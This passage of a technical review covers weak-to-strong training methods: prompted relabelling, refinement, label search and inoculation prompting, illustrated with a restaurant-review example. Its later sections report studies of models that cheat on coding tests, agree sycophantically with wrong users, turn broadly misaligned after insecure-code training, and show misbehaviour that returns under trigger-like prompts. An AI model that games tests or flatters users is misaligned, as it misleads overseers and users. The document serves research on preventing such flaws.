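| Model fine-tuned on weak labels | A linear probe | 78% |
| Model fine-tuned on correct labels | Everything | 82% |

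Training on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the first figure and the last. This training made the intended concept easier to read from the student's activations, even though many of the labels were wrong. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of students trained only on weak labels, so those students' activations contained more information about the right answer than their answers showed.

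This may explain why it helps to train on weak labels first and good ones afterwards, as Mallen and Belrose did. The weak labels make the concept accessible, so fewer good labels are needed to identify it. It may also explain why the two examples mattered less as labels accumulated. If weak labels already make the task more salient, a prompt that does the same helps mainly when there are few labels. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody has used probes on the prompted students.

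Like the accuracy scores, the probes would not reveal a rival concept. Burns and colleagues probed only for the intended concept and found that it had become clearer, but a rival could have become even clearer.

### When a rival is the more salient concept

In all these experiments, the correct answer was probably the most salient thing to learn. Most of the tasks are also familiar from pretraining text, which Mallen and Belrose list as a limitation of their prompting results. They tested the prompted method with one supervisor and one student, and they didn't separately test inputs where a rival concept gives a different answer.

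More recent work suggests that naming the task may not be enough when something else is more salient. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. The base model Llama 3.1 8B gave answers that matched stance when the prompt was about stance. Its answers still matched stance better than correctness when the prompt was about factual correctness, for every prompting and probing method they tried without labels for this task, except some combinations of many probes. Similarly, on online comments, most methods picked up toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

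Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so a student trained with examples in place might behave differently. But if a model relies on political stance instead of the question before fine-tuning, and the supervisor's labels lean the same way, two examples with unreliable labels are unlikely to correct it.

Salience has become a common explanation for untrained models too. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, suggest that examples make "task concepts (and the task format/output tokens) more salient", using one word for the effects on both concept and format. In their results, how much bad examples hurt depends on the task. When the model judged which reply was more helpful and harmless, its score with a single randomly labelled example was within a point of its score with many correct ones. When it checked arithmetic solutions,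 it never got past about 61% with random labels, but reached 68% with correct ones. When it guessed which blog post a man had written, it did worse with randomly labelled examples than with none. Mallen and Belrose found that weak examples do no harm, but they might have found otherwise on tasks like the last two, although training could also have made up for the bad examples.

It is also uncertain whether the method would help a student that already follows instructions, because none of these experiments trained such a model on weak labels with examples in the prompt. Mallen and Belrose did fine-tune one instruction-trained model, GPT-4o-mini, without the two examples, on a broad set of exam questions. Ten good labels were enough for 92% accuracy. On the same questions, 256 good labels brought out most of what the base model Llama-3 70B knew, while even 1,024 did not reliably do so for Llama-3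 8B. They can't say whether GPT-4o-mini needed so few labels because of its size, its earlier training, OpenAI's fine-tuning service or the use of its existing "Yes" and "No" scores in place of a new head. When a student needs only ten labels, examples in the training prompt could save very few, so they would be worth including only if they changed which concept the student learns.

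## Using a prompted strong model to rewrite or replace weak labels

A prompt can also do its work before training starts. The strong model reads the inputs under a chosen framing and writes new labels, and a model then trains on those labels, usually without seeing the prompt. With the restaurant reviews, the steps are:

1. Write a prompt, such as "Was this diner satisfied?", with or without some of the supervisor's labels as examples.
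2. Have the strong model answer it for every review.
3. Train a copy of the strong model on the reviews with these answers as labels.

If the prompt works, the strong model labels the lobster review negative for training, although the supervisor marked it positive. In ordinary training, the weak labels outweigh the prompt as they accumulate. When the prompt shapes the labels, each additional review adds evidence for the concept that the prompt picked out, even if that is the wrong concept, such as ambiance.

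### Weak answers as examples

Somerstep and colleagues call their version "refinement". They put a few of the supervisor's answers into a prompt as demonstrations, add a new question, and have the strong model answer it before it has been fine-tuned on any of the supervisor's answers. They then fine-tune the strong model on its own answers. After this training, GPT-3.5 answered the earlier question about Billy the Kid with the right actor, in pirate style.

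In the main experiment, four small models were instructed to talk like a pirate while answering 100 questions. Each refinement prompt contained five of these answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini were then trained on either the original answers or the refined ones. Their instructions never mentioned pirates during or after training. GPT-4o graded their answers to two sets of 100 test questions, giving each answer one score out of 10 for content and another for style.

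Training on the original answers taught the model the style but lowered its content scores well below the untrained model's, and the drop was larger with poorer supervisors. For example, when asked for rhymes with "instruct", GPT-3.5 trained on Falcon's answers replied in pirate speech that it would instruct the user to find some, while the untrained model listed "conduct", "construct" and other words. After training on refined answers, content scores were close to or slightly above the untrained model's.

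Somerstep and colleagues also compared refinement with two alternatives on GPT-4o-mini. In bootstrapping, the weak answers train GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose answers then train GPT-4o-mini. In the mixed method, every training question appears twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with GPT-4o-mini's own. This stands in for the confidence loss, which they could not use because they had no access to the model's weights. The table averages the scores over the four supervisors:

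| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Mixed answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Refinement is the only method that does reasonably well in all four columns, although on AlpacaEval it transfers less of the style than bootstrapping does. With Falcon as the supervisor, its AlpacaEval style score is only 4.1.

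The pirate task suits refinement because the small models' factual errors don't resemble any other persona, so the demonstrations clearly show a pirate persona. The experiment also leaves out the obvious solution of giving GPT-4o-mini the same instruction as the small models. Refinement from examples is useful mainly when the supervisor can demonstrate a concept that nobody can describe well.

The mathematics experiments are closer to a practical use. Three small models were trained on correct solutions and then wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (harder competition problems). The refinement prompts included three examples for GSM8K and two for MATH. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on the small models' solutions did not improve it on either dataset and often made it substantially worse. Training it on refined solutions improved it. GPT-4o-mini also did better with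 refined solutions than with the originals, but it improved little on its performance before training. It may have had little left to gain, because a refined solution contains only what the strong model can already produce. Both strong models date from 2024, and newer ones presumably have even less to learn from school arithmetic.

The theory behind refinement doesn't fully explain why so few examples were enough. In the bound on the error from wrong concepts, the decay rate ρ for a biased supervisor is

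ρ = (overlap with the intended concept)² / 36σ²

where σ² is the noise in the answers. With the overlap of 0.6 from the earlier example and a noise of 1, ρ is 0.01. Five demonstrations then reduce the bound by about 5%, and a hundredfold reduction takes about 460. But the theory treats each answer as a single number, and a paragraph of pirate speech carries far more evidence than that.

### A description of the concept, or a request for corrections

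A refinement prompt can also ask the strong model to put the concept into words. In the variant that Somerstep and colleagues call infer-and-respond, the strong model reads a batch of weak answers and describes their common style in one sentence. It then answers the questions using a second prompt that includes this sentence but not the weak answers. In one experiment, the small models explained science through analogies, and the strong model described their technique as friendly and engaging, with "relatable examples and metaphors". Training on the resulting answers improved style scores and preserved content.

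A person can also check the sentence. If the model described the restaurant labels as "positive when the review mentions the decor", the website's staff could correct the description before any training. This works only if the model names the rule it is using, which the GPT-3 models often failed to do on AmbiBench.

Inferring the concept behind weak labels can backfire when the errors in those labels suggest a different concept. Somerstep and colleagues wanted a model to write more often about women in 52 male-dominated jobs. Their weak labels were short biographies of famous women into which a GPT model had inserted factual errors. One biography described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a botanist with a Nobel Prize in Literature. When the strong model had to infer the values behind such biographies, it picked up harmful ones from the false accounts of women's achievements.

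They therefore showed it one biography at a time, with an instruction to improve the answer and no request to infer anything. The next table gives GPT-4o's accuracy grades for biographies of the 52 women, and the share of stories about a woman when the prompt named only the job:

| Model | Training data | Accuracy out of 10 | Stories about a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | None | 8.97 | 71% |
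| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Faulty biographies | 7.80 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Improved biographies | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 8.76 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Faulty biographies | 6.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Improved biographies | 8.77 | 98% |

Training on the improved biographies kept most of the shift towards women without the loss of accuracy. GPT-4o-mini again had less room to shift, since it wrote mostly about women before training.

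A model that sees the faulty answer can also carry over some of its errors. One faulty biography described Judith Love Cohen, an aerospace engineer who worked on the system that helped Apollo 13 return safely, as a marine biologist who worked on a stranded ship called Arctic Explorer 13. The model's improved version corrected her profession but still credited her with saving the ship. Showing the supervisor's "positive" label next to the lobster review in a prompt might have a similar effect, so leaving the label out is probably safer.

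### Why refined labels stay biased

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, generalize the earlier framework of latent concepts and reach a less favourable result. They find that neither training on weak labels nor refinement would recover the ideal student exactly, even with unlimited data.

Training on weak labels fails because more data doesn't remove the supervisor's bias, as in the 2024 analysis, while refinement fails because the strong model never becomes completely certain of the concept. Its answers average over concepts, as in Xie and colleagues' account, and a wrong concept keeps some weight unless the demonstrations are impossible under it. Suppose that after the demonstrations, the model puts 90% of its weight on sentiment and 10% on ambiance. When the two rules disagree, about one refined label in ten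 will follow ambiance, however many reviews the model relabels. A student that reproduces these probabilities will also follow ambiance about 10% of the time on those reviews.

In the 2024 theorem, the error from wrong concepts shrinks towards zero as the number of demonstrations in each prompt grows. The 2025 analysis keeps that number fixed and increases only the amount of data, so the two results don't contradict each other. The later analysis describes practice better because real prompts hold a limited number of examples.

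The bias may be harmless for a classifier. In the 90% example, a student that always chooses the more likely label would still be right on every review. The bias becomes serious for a classifier if the wrong concept gets more than half the weight. It also matters more when the student writes text or estimates a number.

Correcting one weak label at a time can also fail because the strong model has no information about how the supervisor errs. The weight on a wrong concept falls exponentially with the squared difference between the weak answers the model predicts under that concept and those it predicts under the intended one. But if a weak answer is unlike any the model predicts under the intended concept, the model may attribute it to another concept. A "positive" label on the lobster review is such an answer, and ambiance is an obvious explanation for it.

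Somerstep and colleagues then build a method without this bias. It estimates the separate concepts in the strong model's answers and in the weak answers, then matches each weak concept to the nearest strong one. The final model takes the proportions of the concepts from the supervisor and their content from the strong model, so it never copies a weak answer.

They treat the method as an ideal to compare against, because nobody can list all the concepts in a language model. In a small test, they assumed that GPT-4o-mini's answers came from a mixture of two personas. They grouped the answers by similarity, picked the group nearest to the weak answers and trained GPT-4o-mini on it. This model learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas refinement taught only part of the persona and training on the weak answers lowered accuracy. They didn't try the method on GSM8K, but refined labels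 fell short there too, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did better after training on GPT-4o's solutions.

Even the ideal method would fail on the restaurant reviews. It assumes that the supervisor's imperfect version of each concept is closer to the strong model's version of that concept than to any of the strong model's other concepts. The invented labels fit ambiance better than sentiment, so the method would match them to ambiance.

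### Prompts that leave out the weak labels

One way to avoid the supervisor's biases is to use several prompts that describe the concept differently. Smith and colleagues (2022) used prompts as labelling functions, which are rules that each vote on an input's label, and combined the votes statistically. For the reviews, the prompts might be "Does the diner praise the food?", "Would the diner return?" and "Does the diner complain about the staff?" Pattern-exploiting training also combines the answers to several prompts, but only after training on labelled examples.

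If three prompts are each right on 80% of reviews, a majority vote is right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can also mislead a statistical method that estimates each prompt's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. If two of the three prompts actually measure ambiance, they will agree with each other most often and may get the most weight.

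*Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) starts with randomly labelled demonstrations and uses the model's confidence to select better ones, without a supervisor or a carefully written set of questions. Random labels can be enough to start with because the demonstrations still convey the format and the kind of input, as Min and colleagues found. But confidence doesn't show which concept an answer follows, so a model that judges reviews by ambiance could be very confident that the lobster review is positive.

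Other prompts contain a few good labels, and the prompted model's own answers serve as the weak labels. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2024) uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives 16 labelled demonstrations before each of 100 unlabelled inputs. The student receives only the input and learns to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Its training updates a small added module with 0.1–0.3% as many parameters as the model. Jukić's doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), presents the method as a way to use unlabelled text when labels are scarce.

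The student could be expected to match its teacher at best, but it usually did better. These are scores in percent for Llama 3 8B on four of the nine tasks:

| Task | No examples | 16 examples in the prompt (teacher) | Fine-tuning with prompt patterns | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (implication) | 62.3 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 86.0 |
| SST (sentiment) | 79.1 | 93.5 | 93.8 | 96.1 |
| MNLI (implication) | 59.9 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 73.1 |
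| Elementary mathematics | 31.5 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 49.5 |

For this student, the teacher's demonstrations appeared in a new order on each pass over the data. A prompted model's answers depend partly on that order, so averaging over several orders removes some of the noise. This averaging can't be the main reason for the gain, because a student whose teacher kept one fixed order still reached 83.4% on RTE.

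Jukić and Šnajder attribute the rest to corrections that spread between similar inputs. The student corrected more of the teacher's mistakes as training continued. On new inputs, it was most likely to correct a wrong answer when the input resembled a training example that the teacher had labelled correctly. When there was no such training example, it more often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

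This explanation suggests that mistakes would be harder to correct if a teacher labelled by ambiance. They would fall on similar reviews, such as complaints that mention decor, so few of their neighbours would be correctly labelled. The experiments don't test this, because the demonstrations used the datasets' own labels. The gain was also smaller on related data. A student trained on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, scored 69.0% on RTE, compared with 66.3% for ordinary prompting with QNLI examples.

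### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues discard the weak labels and have the model find its own. Their method searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy for the model to predict from the others:

score = α × Σ log P(label | input, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the labels follow one concept that the model can recognize from examples. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as labeling reply A better than reply B and also B better than A. The constant α, which Wen and colleagues usually set between 20 and 50, balances the two.

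Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up:

1. Give about eight inputs random labels.
2. Pick another input, or one that already has a label, and ask the model for the likeliest label given all the other examples.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

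The intended concept appears by name only in the input's wording. In the helpfulness task, for example, each input ends with the claim that one response "is more helpful and harmless" than the other, and the model labels the claim true or false.

The next table compares Llama 3 models after training on different labels, in percent. To get the GPT-4o labels, Wen and colleagues prompted GPT-4o ten times per input without examples and took the majority answer:

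| Source of the labels | Arithmetic solutions | True answers | More helpful reply | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |
| One person per example | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| The search | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |

The search came within about one point of correct labels wherever the two were compared, and it did better than GPT-4o's labels on all four tasks. GPT-4o had been trained extensively on human feedback, but it judged each input separately, whereas each label in the search depends on the others.

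Wen and colleagues also made a set of labels that was as accurate as the search's labels but had its mistakes placed at random. These labels worked much less well as examples in a prompt, even though random mistakes did students less harm than systematic ones in the weak-to-strong experiments. This is probably because the search's mistakes follow the model's own understanding of the task, so they don't point it towards another concept. For the same reason, the search's labels can't correct anything the model has misunderstood.

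The method also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used a version of the search to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They then used these labels to train the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet into a reward model, which scores replies during further training. An assistant trained with this reward model performed as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good.

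Without the contradiction check, the search on the helpfulness task almost always ended by giving every pair the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless. This rarely happened on the task of recognizing true answers.

A more basic limitation is that the search finds a concept only if it is salient to the model under the given wording. This is why it failed on the poems about the sun, although the labels would have been easy to predict if the pattern had been salient. The search also recovers well from wrong initial labels. On the task of recognizing true answers, accuracy fell only moderately when all eight were wrong. The search could therefore presumably overrule initial labels that correctly favour poems about the sun.

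A prompt that names the concept may still fail to elicit it. On the political statements used by Canavan and colleagues, prompts about factual correctness elicited political stance instead. Labels based on stance can be just as predictable and free of contradictions as labels based on correctness, so neither part of the score would reveal the mistake.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to trust this kind of search. It treats debate between models, repeated self-labelling, and Wen and colleagues' method as ways of favouring answers that the pretrained model can describe briefly. A large model can fit a small set of correct labels in many ways, and favouring brief descriptions helps choose among them. Among the priors available in practice, the pretrained model gives the tightest worst-case guarantee because it is closest to the distribution that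 produced the data. But a trainer's unusual preference, such as for poems about the sun, may be very improbable under that distribution.

### Drift over repeated rounds

If one round of relabelling improves the labels, further rounds might improve them again, but EleutherAI's two rounds, in which a trained student relabelled the data for a fresh copy, brought no consistent gain. EleutherAI had a good argument for trying this. If the student's labels are better than the supervisor's, a second student that copies them exactly does no worse than the first, and it might overfit less.

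Relabelling gradually replaces the supervisor's influence with the student's preferences, which can help or do harm. In a hypothetical example limited to reviews on which sentiment and ambiance disagree, each round halves the odds of an ambiance label if sentiment is more salient to the student and doubles them if ambiance is more salient.

| Rounds of relabelling | Poor supervisor, sentiment more salient | Good supervisor, ambiance more salient |
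|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% follow ambiance | 20% follow ambiance |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% |

EleutherAI anticipated that after enough rounds, the supervisor's labels would hardly matter and the student's own biases would determine which concept it learns. The experiment ran only two rounds, too few to test for this drift, so it is evidence against an easy gain from relabelling but not evidence that the drift occurs. It also used a fine-tuned student without a task prompt. Naming the intended concept in a prompt every round might slow or reverse the drift, if the model uses the prompt.

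EleutherAI concludes that anyone who relies on weak-to-strong training needs a more reliable check than ordinary human labels. Wen and colleagues likewise say people must still verify that the model interprets an instruction as intended. For the restaurant reviews, the website could have someone carefully label a few dozen reviews on which the two rules disagree, keep them out of training, and test the student on them after each round. Measuring agreement with the original supervisor could not replace this test, because that agreement falls in both columns of the table.

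## Training prompts that name the fault in the labels

Inoculation prompting keeps the faulty labels and changes the instruction to fit them, instead of relabelling the data to fit the instruction. Every training prompt asks for the flaw in the labels, and the trainer removes this request before the model goes into use. The model then usually shows the flaw less than it would have if trained on the same labels with an ordinary prompt.

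For the restaurant reviews, the added sentence might be "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." With that sentence in the prompt, the model gives a higher probability to a high score for the lobster review, so training changes the model less.

Two groups tested the idea at the same time. Wichers and colleagues worked mostly with small open models, while Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, worked mostly with GPT-4.1.

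### The experiment on restaurant reviews

Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score CEBaB reviews from 0 to 4. In the training set, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt ended with a list of the aspects the review mentioned, such as "food, service", which made the link between ambiance and high scores easier to learn. The test set reversed that link, so a model that relied on it would score most reviews incorrectly. The researchers averaged the accuracy for each of the five scores, over at least 10 training runs.

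They tried six inoculation prompts. Four describe the training data:

- "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."
- "Reviews with ambiance in the Review categories have higher sentiment than other reviews."
- "Reviews about ambiance have higher sentiment than other reviews."
- a statement that reviews with the ambiance category score 3 or 4 and the rest score 0, 1 or 2

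The other two tell the model what to do:

- "Give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment than other reviews."
- "Give reviews with review category ambiance a higher sentiment than other reviews."

The best prompt restored most of the accuracy that the model lost by training on the shortcut. Even the worst prompt did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a test-time warning that any review can have any score "regardless of category". The warning made only a small difference on its own, and it usually improved the results slightly when added after inoculated training.

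Control prompts that made the same claim about food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much less well, so the benefit doesn't come merely from adding a sentence in training and removing it for the test. Among the six real prompts, describing the pattern worked better than giving an order, and saying explicitly that ambiance was a category helped. Stating the exact scores worked slightly worse than saying "higher".

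The list of aspects made the shortcut unusually obvious, so Wichers and colleagues also ran a version without the list, where the shortcut was the mention of food. Inoculation again did significantly better than all the baselines.

The experiment has two limits as a model of weak supervision. All the labels were correct, so it doesn't show how well the same sentence would work with a supervisor that also gives high scores to some unhappy diners. The reversed test can't detect overcorrection, because a model that had learned to mark reviews down for mentioning ambiance would do well on it too.

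### Cheating, flattery and abuse

Wichers and colleagues tested three other flaws:

| Model | What the training answers showed | What the prompt asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B base | Code that returns the expected answer to the one visible test | Code that works only on that test | More correct solutions and less cheating |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Praise and agreement for users whose arithmetic was always right | Behaviour that assumes the user is right | Less agreement with wrong answers, often with slightly lower accuracy |
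| Qwen-2-7B base | Persuasive but abusive replies to Reddit posts | A mean or harassing reply | Less harassment with four of five prompts, and slightly more persuasive replies |

The coding experiment comes closest to training on wrong labels, because in its main version every training solution was a cheat. With two of the four prompts, the model still solved more problems after training than before. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it learned from the cheats how to follow instructions and write valid code.

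In the arithmetic experiment, including requests for praise in the training prompts made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes. A prompt seems to protect against the behaviour it names, but not necessarily against others that accompany it.

A trainer who can't tell which labels are faulty would have to add the prompt to good examples as well. When Wichers and colleagues trained models on data without the flaw, the inoculation prompts didn't significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, although the Reddit model became worse at following instructions in general.

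### What the prompt leaves for training to teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, derive the effect from a standard result about training with rewards. Suppose training raises the reward but also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The best possible outcome is then

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The formula also works backwards. If *q* is how often the labels give an answer and *p* is the starting model's probability for it, training on the labels amounts to rewarding the answer by

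observed reward = β log [q(answer | input) / p(answer | input)]

plus a constant that is the same for every answer. An answer that the labels give more often than the model does earns a positive reward. Adding a prompt *s* changes the model's starting probability but not the labels, so the reward becomes

remaining reward = β log [q(answer | input) / p(answer | input, s)]

= observed reward − β log [p(answer | input, s) / p(answer | input)]

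The subtracted term is how much more likely the prompt has already made the answer. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the flaw. Training then builds only the remaining reward into the weights.

Suppose that, on reviews where sentiment and ambiance disagree, the labels follow ambiance 90% of the time and the model does so 10% of the time before training. The log odds are ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 for the labels and −2.2 for the model, a gap of 4.4. If a prompt raises the model's rate to 80%, its log odds become ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4, which leaves a gap of 0.8. If training closes that gap and the change carries over fully when the trainer removes the prompt, the model's log odds end at −2.2 + 0.8 = −1.4, so it follows ambiance on 20% of these reviews. If training closed the full gap without the added prompt, the model would follow ambiance on 90%.

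The table extends the calculation to other invented prompts. Every figure is for reviews on which the two rules disagree:

| Training prompt | Follows ambiance before training | Gap left to close | Follows ambiance after training, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the intended concept | 2% | 6.1 | 98% |
| Irrelevant, or none | 10% | 4.4 | 90% |
| Hints at the flaw | 50% | 2.2 | 50% |
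| Asks for the flaw | 80% | 0.8 | 20% |
| Matches the labels exactly | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| Exaggerates the flaw | 97% | −1.3 | 3% |

In the last row, the prompted model shows the flaw more often than the labels do, so training leaves the model with less of the flaw than it started with.

Full carry-over is a strong assumption. Wichers and colleagues tested a similar assumption with GPT-4.1 mini by rating eight traits, such as brevity and optimism, from 0 to 100 before and after training. The traits changed nearly as much without the prompt as with it, though the change without it was somewhat smaller when the effect was large. They also saw a case of the overcorrection described in the last row.

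The same tests show that a prompt can remove behaviour the trainer wanted. When the training answers were playful and brief, prompting for brevity during training produced a model that was almost as playful as one trained the ordinary way, but had learned almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, prompting for playfulness also blocked the empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. A good inoculation prompt therefore has to make the flaw more likely without doing the same for the wanted behaviour.

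In the restaurant experiment, the ambiance rule already separates the high scores from the low ones, so with an effective prompt the model can learn little about sentiment from the labels. Llama presumably didn't need to, because it could already judge sentiment before training. A student that had to learn the intended concept from the labels might do worse.

### Naming the intended concept instead

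A prompt such as "Was this diner satisfied?" (first row of the table) makes the untrained model more accurate, so it suits zero-shot prompting and relabelling. During training it has the opposite effect, because the model gives a lower probability to each label that follows ambiance, which leaves a larger gap for training to close. In the example, the model would follow ambiance on 98% of these reviews once the trainer removed the prompt. Keeping the prompt wouldn't help much. The model would still follow ambiance on 90% of them, because it would have been trained to match the labels with the prompt present.

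These figures assume that the student trains until it matches the labels. If training stops early, the student may keep much of the advantage a good prompt gave it. In the earlier Bayesian account, naming the intended concept raises its prior, but enough labels can outweigh that prior. An inoculation prompt instead makes the faulty labels likely, so adding more of them need not put much more pressure on the student to change.

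In preliminary experiments on code and Reddit replies, Wichers and colleagues found signs that inoculation prevents the flaw less well when training lasts longer. They suspect that training overrides the model's initial interpretation of the prompt, and propose preserving it by mixing in examples of general instruction following.

A trainer can both name the flaw in the prompt during training and name the intended concept in the prompt afterwards. The restaurant experiment did something similar by adding the warning at test time. Most trainers can say what they want the labels to mean, but they can name the flaw only if they have noticed it.

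### Choosing a prompt before training

According to the derivation, the best prompts make the untrained model show the flaw most, so a trainer can compare many prompts before running any training. For the reviews, Wichers and colleagues scored a prompt by the model's accuracy on reviews where ambiance went with high scores minus its accuracy on reviews where the link was reversed. The correlation between prompt scores and the results of inoculated training was 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for abusive replies, and 0.57 for both flattery and cheating by the larger model Mixtral.

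The correlations include neutral and unrelated prompts, which no trainer would choose. They therefore come partly from separating relevant prompts from irrelevant ones, which is easier than ranking the relevant ones. In the arithmetic experiment, every prompt that failed to elicit extra agreement also failed as an inoculation, but three prompts that elicited a lot of extra agreement didn't work well either. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. The derivation doesn't explain why changing one verb matters so much when the prompts elicit the flaw at similar rates.

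The rule can also miss good prompts. None of the prompts made Qwen-2-7B base cheat on code before training, yet training with them reduced cheating. With Mixtral, an example of a cheating solution elicited no cheating but still inoculated well. These results are compatible with explaining away, because a prompt can make cheating much more likely while leaving it too rare to observe. If a prompt raises the probability of cheating from one in a million to one in a thousand, it closes 6.9 nats of the gap, but a test of 100 answers would probably still find no cheating. Measuring the probability of the faulty training answers directly, with and without the prompt, might therefore be a better guide than counting how often the flaw appears.

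### Testing the explanation

Tan and colleagues rewrote correct answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and GPT-4.1 learned both habits from them. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English and still often used capitals. When they included an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and used almost no capitals. The separation wasn't perfect, since the Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less, though not the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

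If the method works because of what a prompt leads the model to expect, a phrase with no relevant meaning should work once the model has learned to associate it with the flaw. To test this, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish under one of these prompts. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as a prompt that named the language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the result only partly supports the explanation.

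They also tested a rival explanation, that the model simply ties whatever it learns to whatever prompt is present. For models trained on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced later misbehaviour, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

The misbehaviour in that experiment went well beyond code. Training on a narrow flaw can make a model harmful on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this on three datasets, but the models kept the narrow habits the data taught, such as writing insecure code. As with praise and agreement, the reduction was roughly limited to the behaviour the prompt named.

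*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured the training signal while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give "evil" replies. Inoculation prompts lowered the model's average loss on the replies from 3.70 to 3.36 nats per token, whereas neutral prompts raised it to 3.83. Explaining away predicts this difference. Neutral and random prompts left at least 95% of the evil behaviour in place after training.

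The prompts also changed the direction of training. Without them, each update pushed the model's internal activity towards a direction associated with evil replies, and with them this push fell almost to zero. Losing this push does not seem enough to explain why the method works, because removing that part of the update by hand, with no inoculation prompt, barely reduced the evil behaviour (from 90.0 to 89.6 on a 100-point scale). The lower loss fits the explanation, but nobody has yet shown all the steps from a lower loss to a better model.

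Grant and colleagues also found some support for the rival explanation. Most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) differed between training and testing, so some of what the model learned was tied to its training context.

In their experiments, a single fixed prompt protected the model much better than a random choice from several. The sycophancy score was 94.1 without protection, 41.1 with three alternating prompts and 5.6 on average with a single one. But when all the evil replies were in capitals, the single prompt also stopped the model from learning the capitals. This side effect was stronger because Grant and colleagues trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the replies. Inoculation did little for models that already had the flaw, so it is better to add the prompt at the start than to retrain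 a student that has already copied its supervisor.

Bhalla and colleagues tested their account by planting traits, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the examples used to train Llama-3.1-8B. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced these traits. But other methods worked better on an existing dataset whose preferred answers led the model to overuse formatting such as bold text and emoji. One subtracted a score for the unwanted style from the reward, and another left the offending tokens out of training.

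### When the flaw comes back

Inoculated training still teaches the model to produce the flaw under the inoculation prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined models trained on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the character of Hitler. Inoculation prevented misbehaviour on standard test questions, but the misbehaviour returned when the system prompt contained the inoculation prompt or a harmless sentence of a similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. It was less common, but still present, when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

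Other methods share this weakness with inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also found hidden misbehaviour when they diluted the bad data with good data, and when they followed training on bad data with up to 10,000 good examples. In all these cases, testing only on ordinary questions would have missed the misbehaviour.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the flaw came back most under prompts that put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the flaw's return better than the prompt's similarity to the training prompt in wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5.

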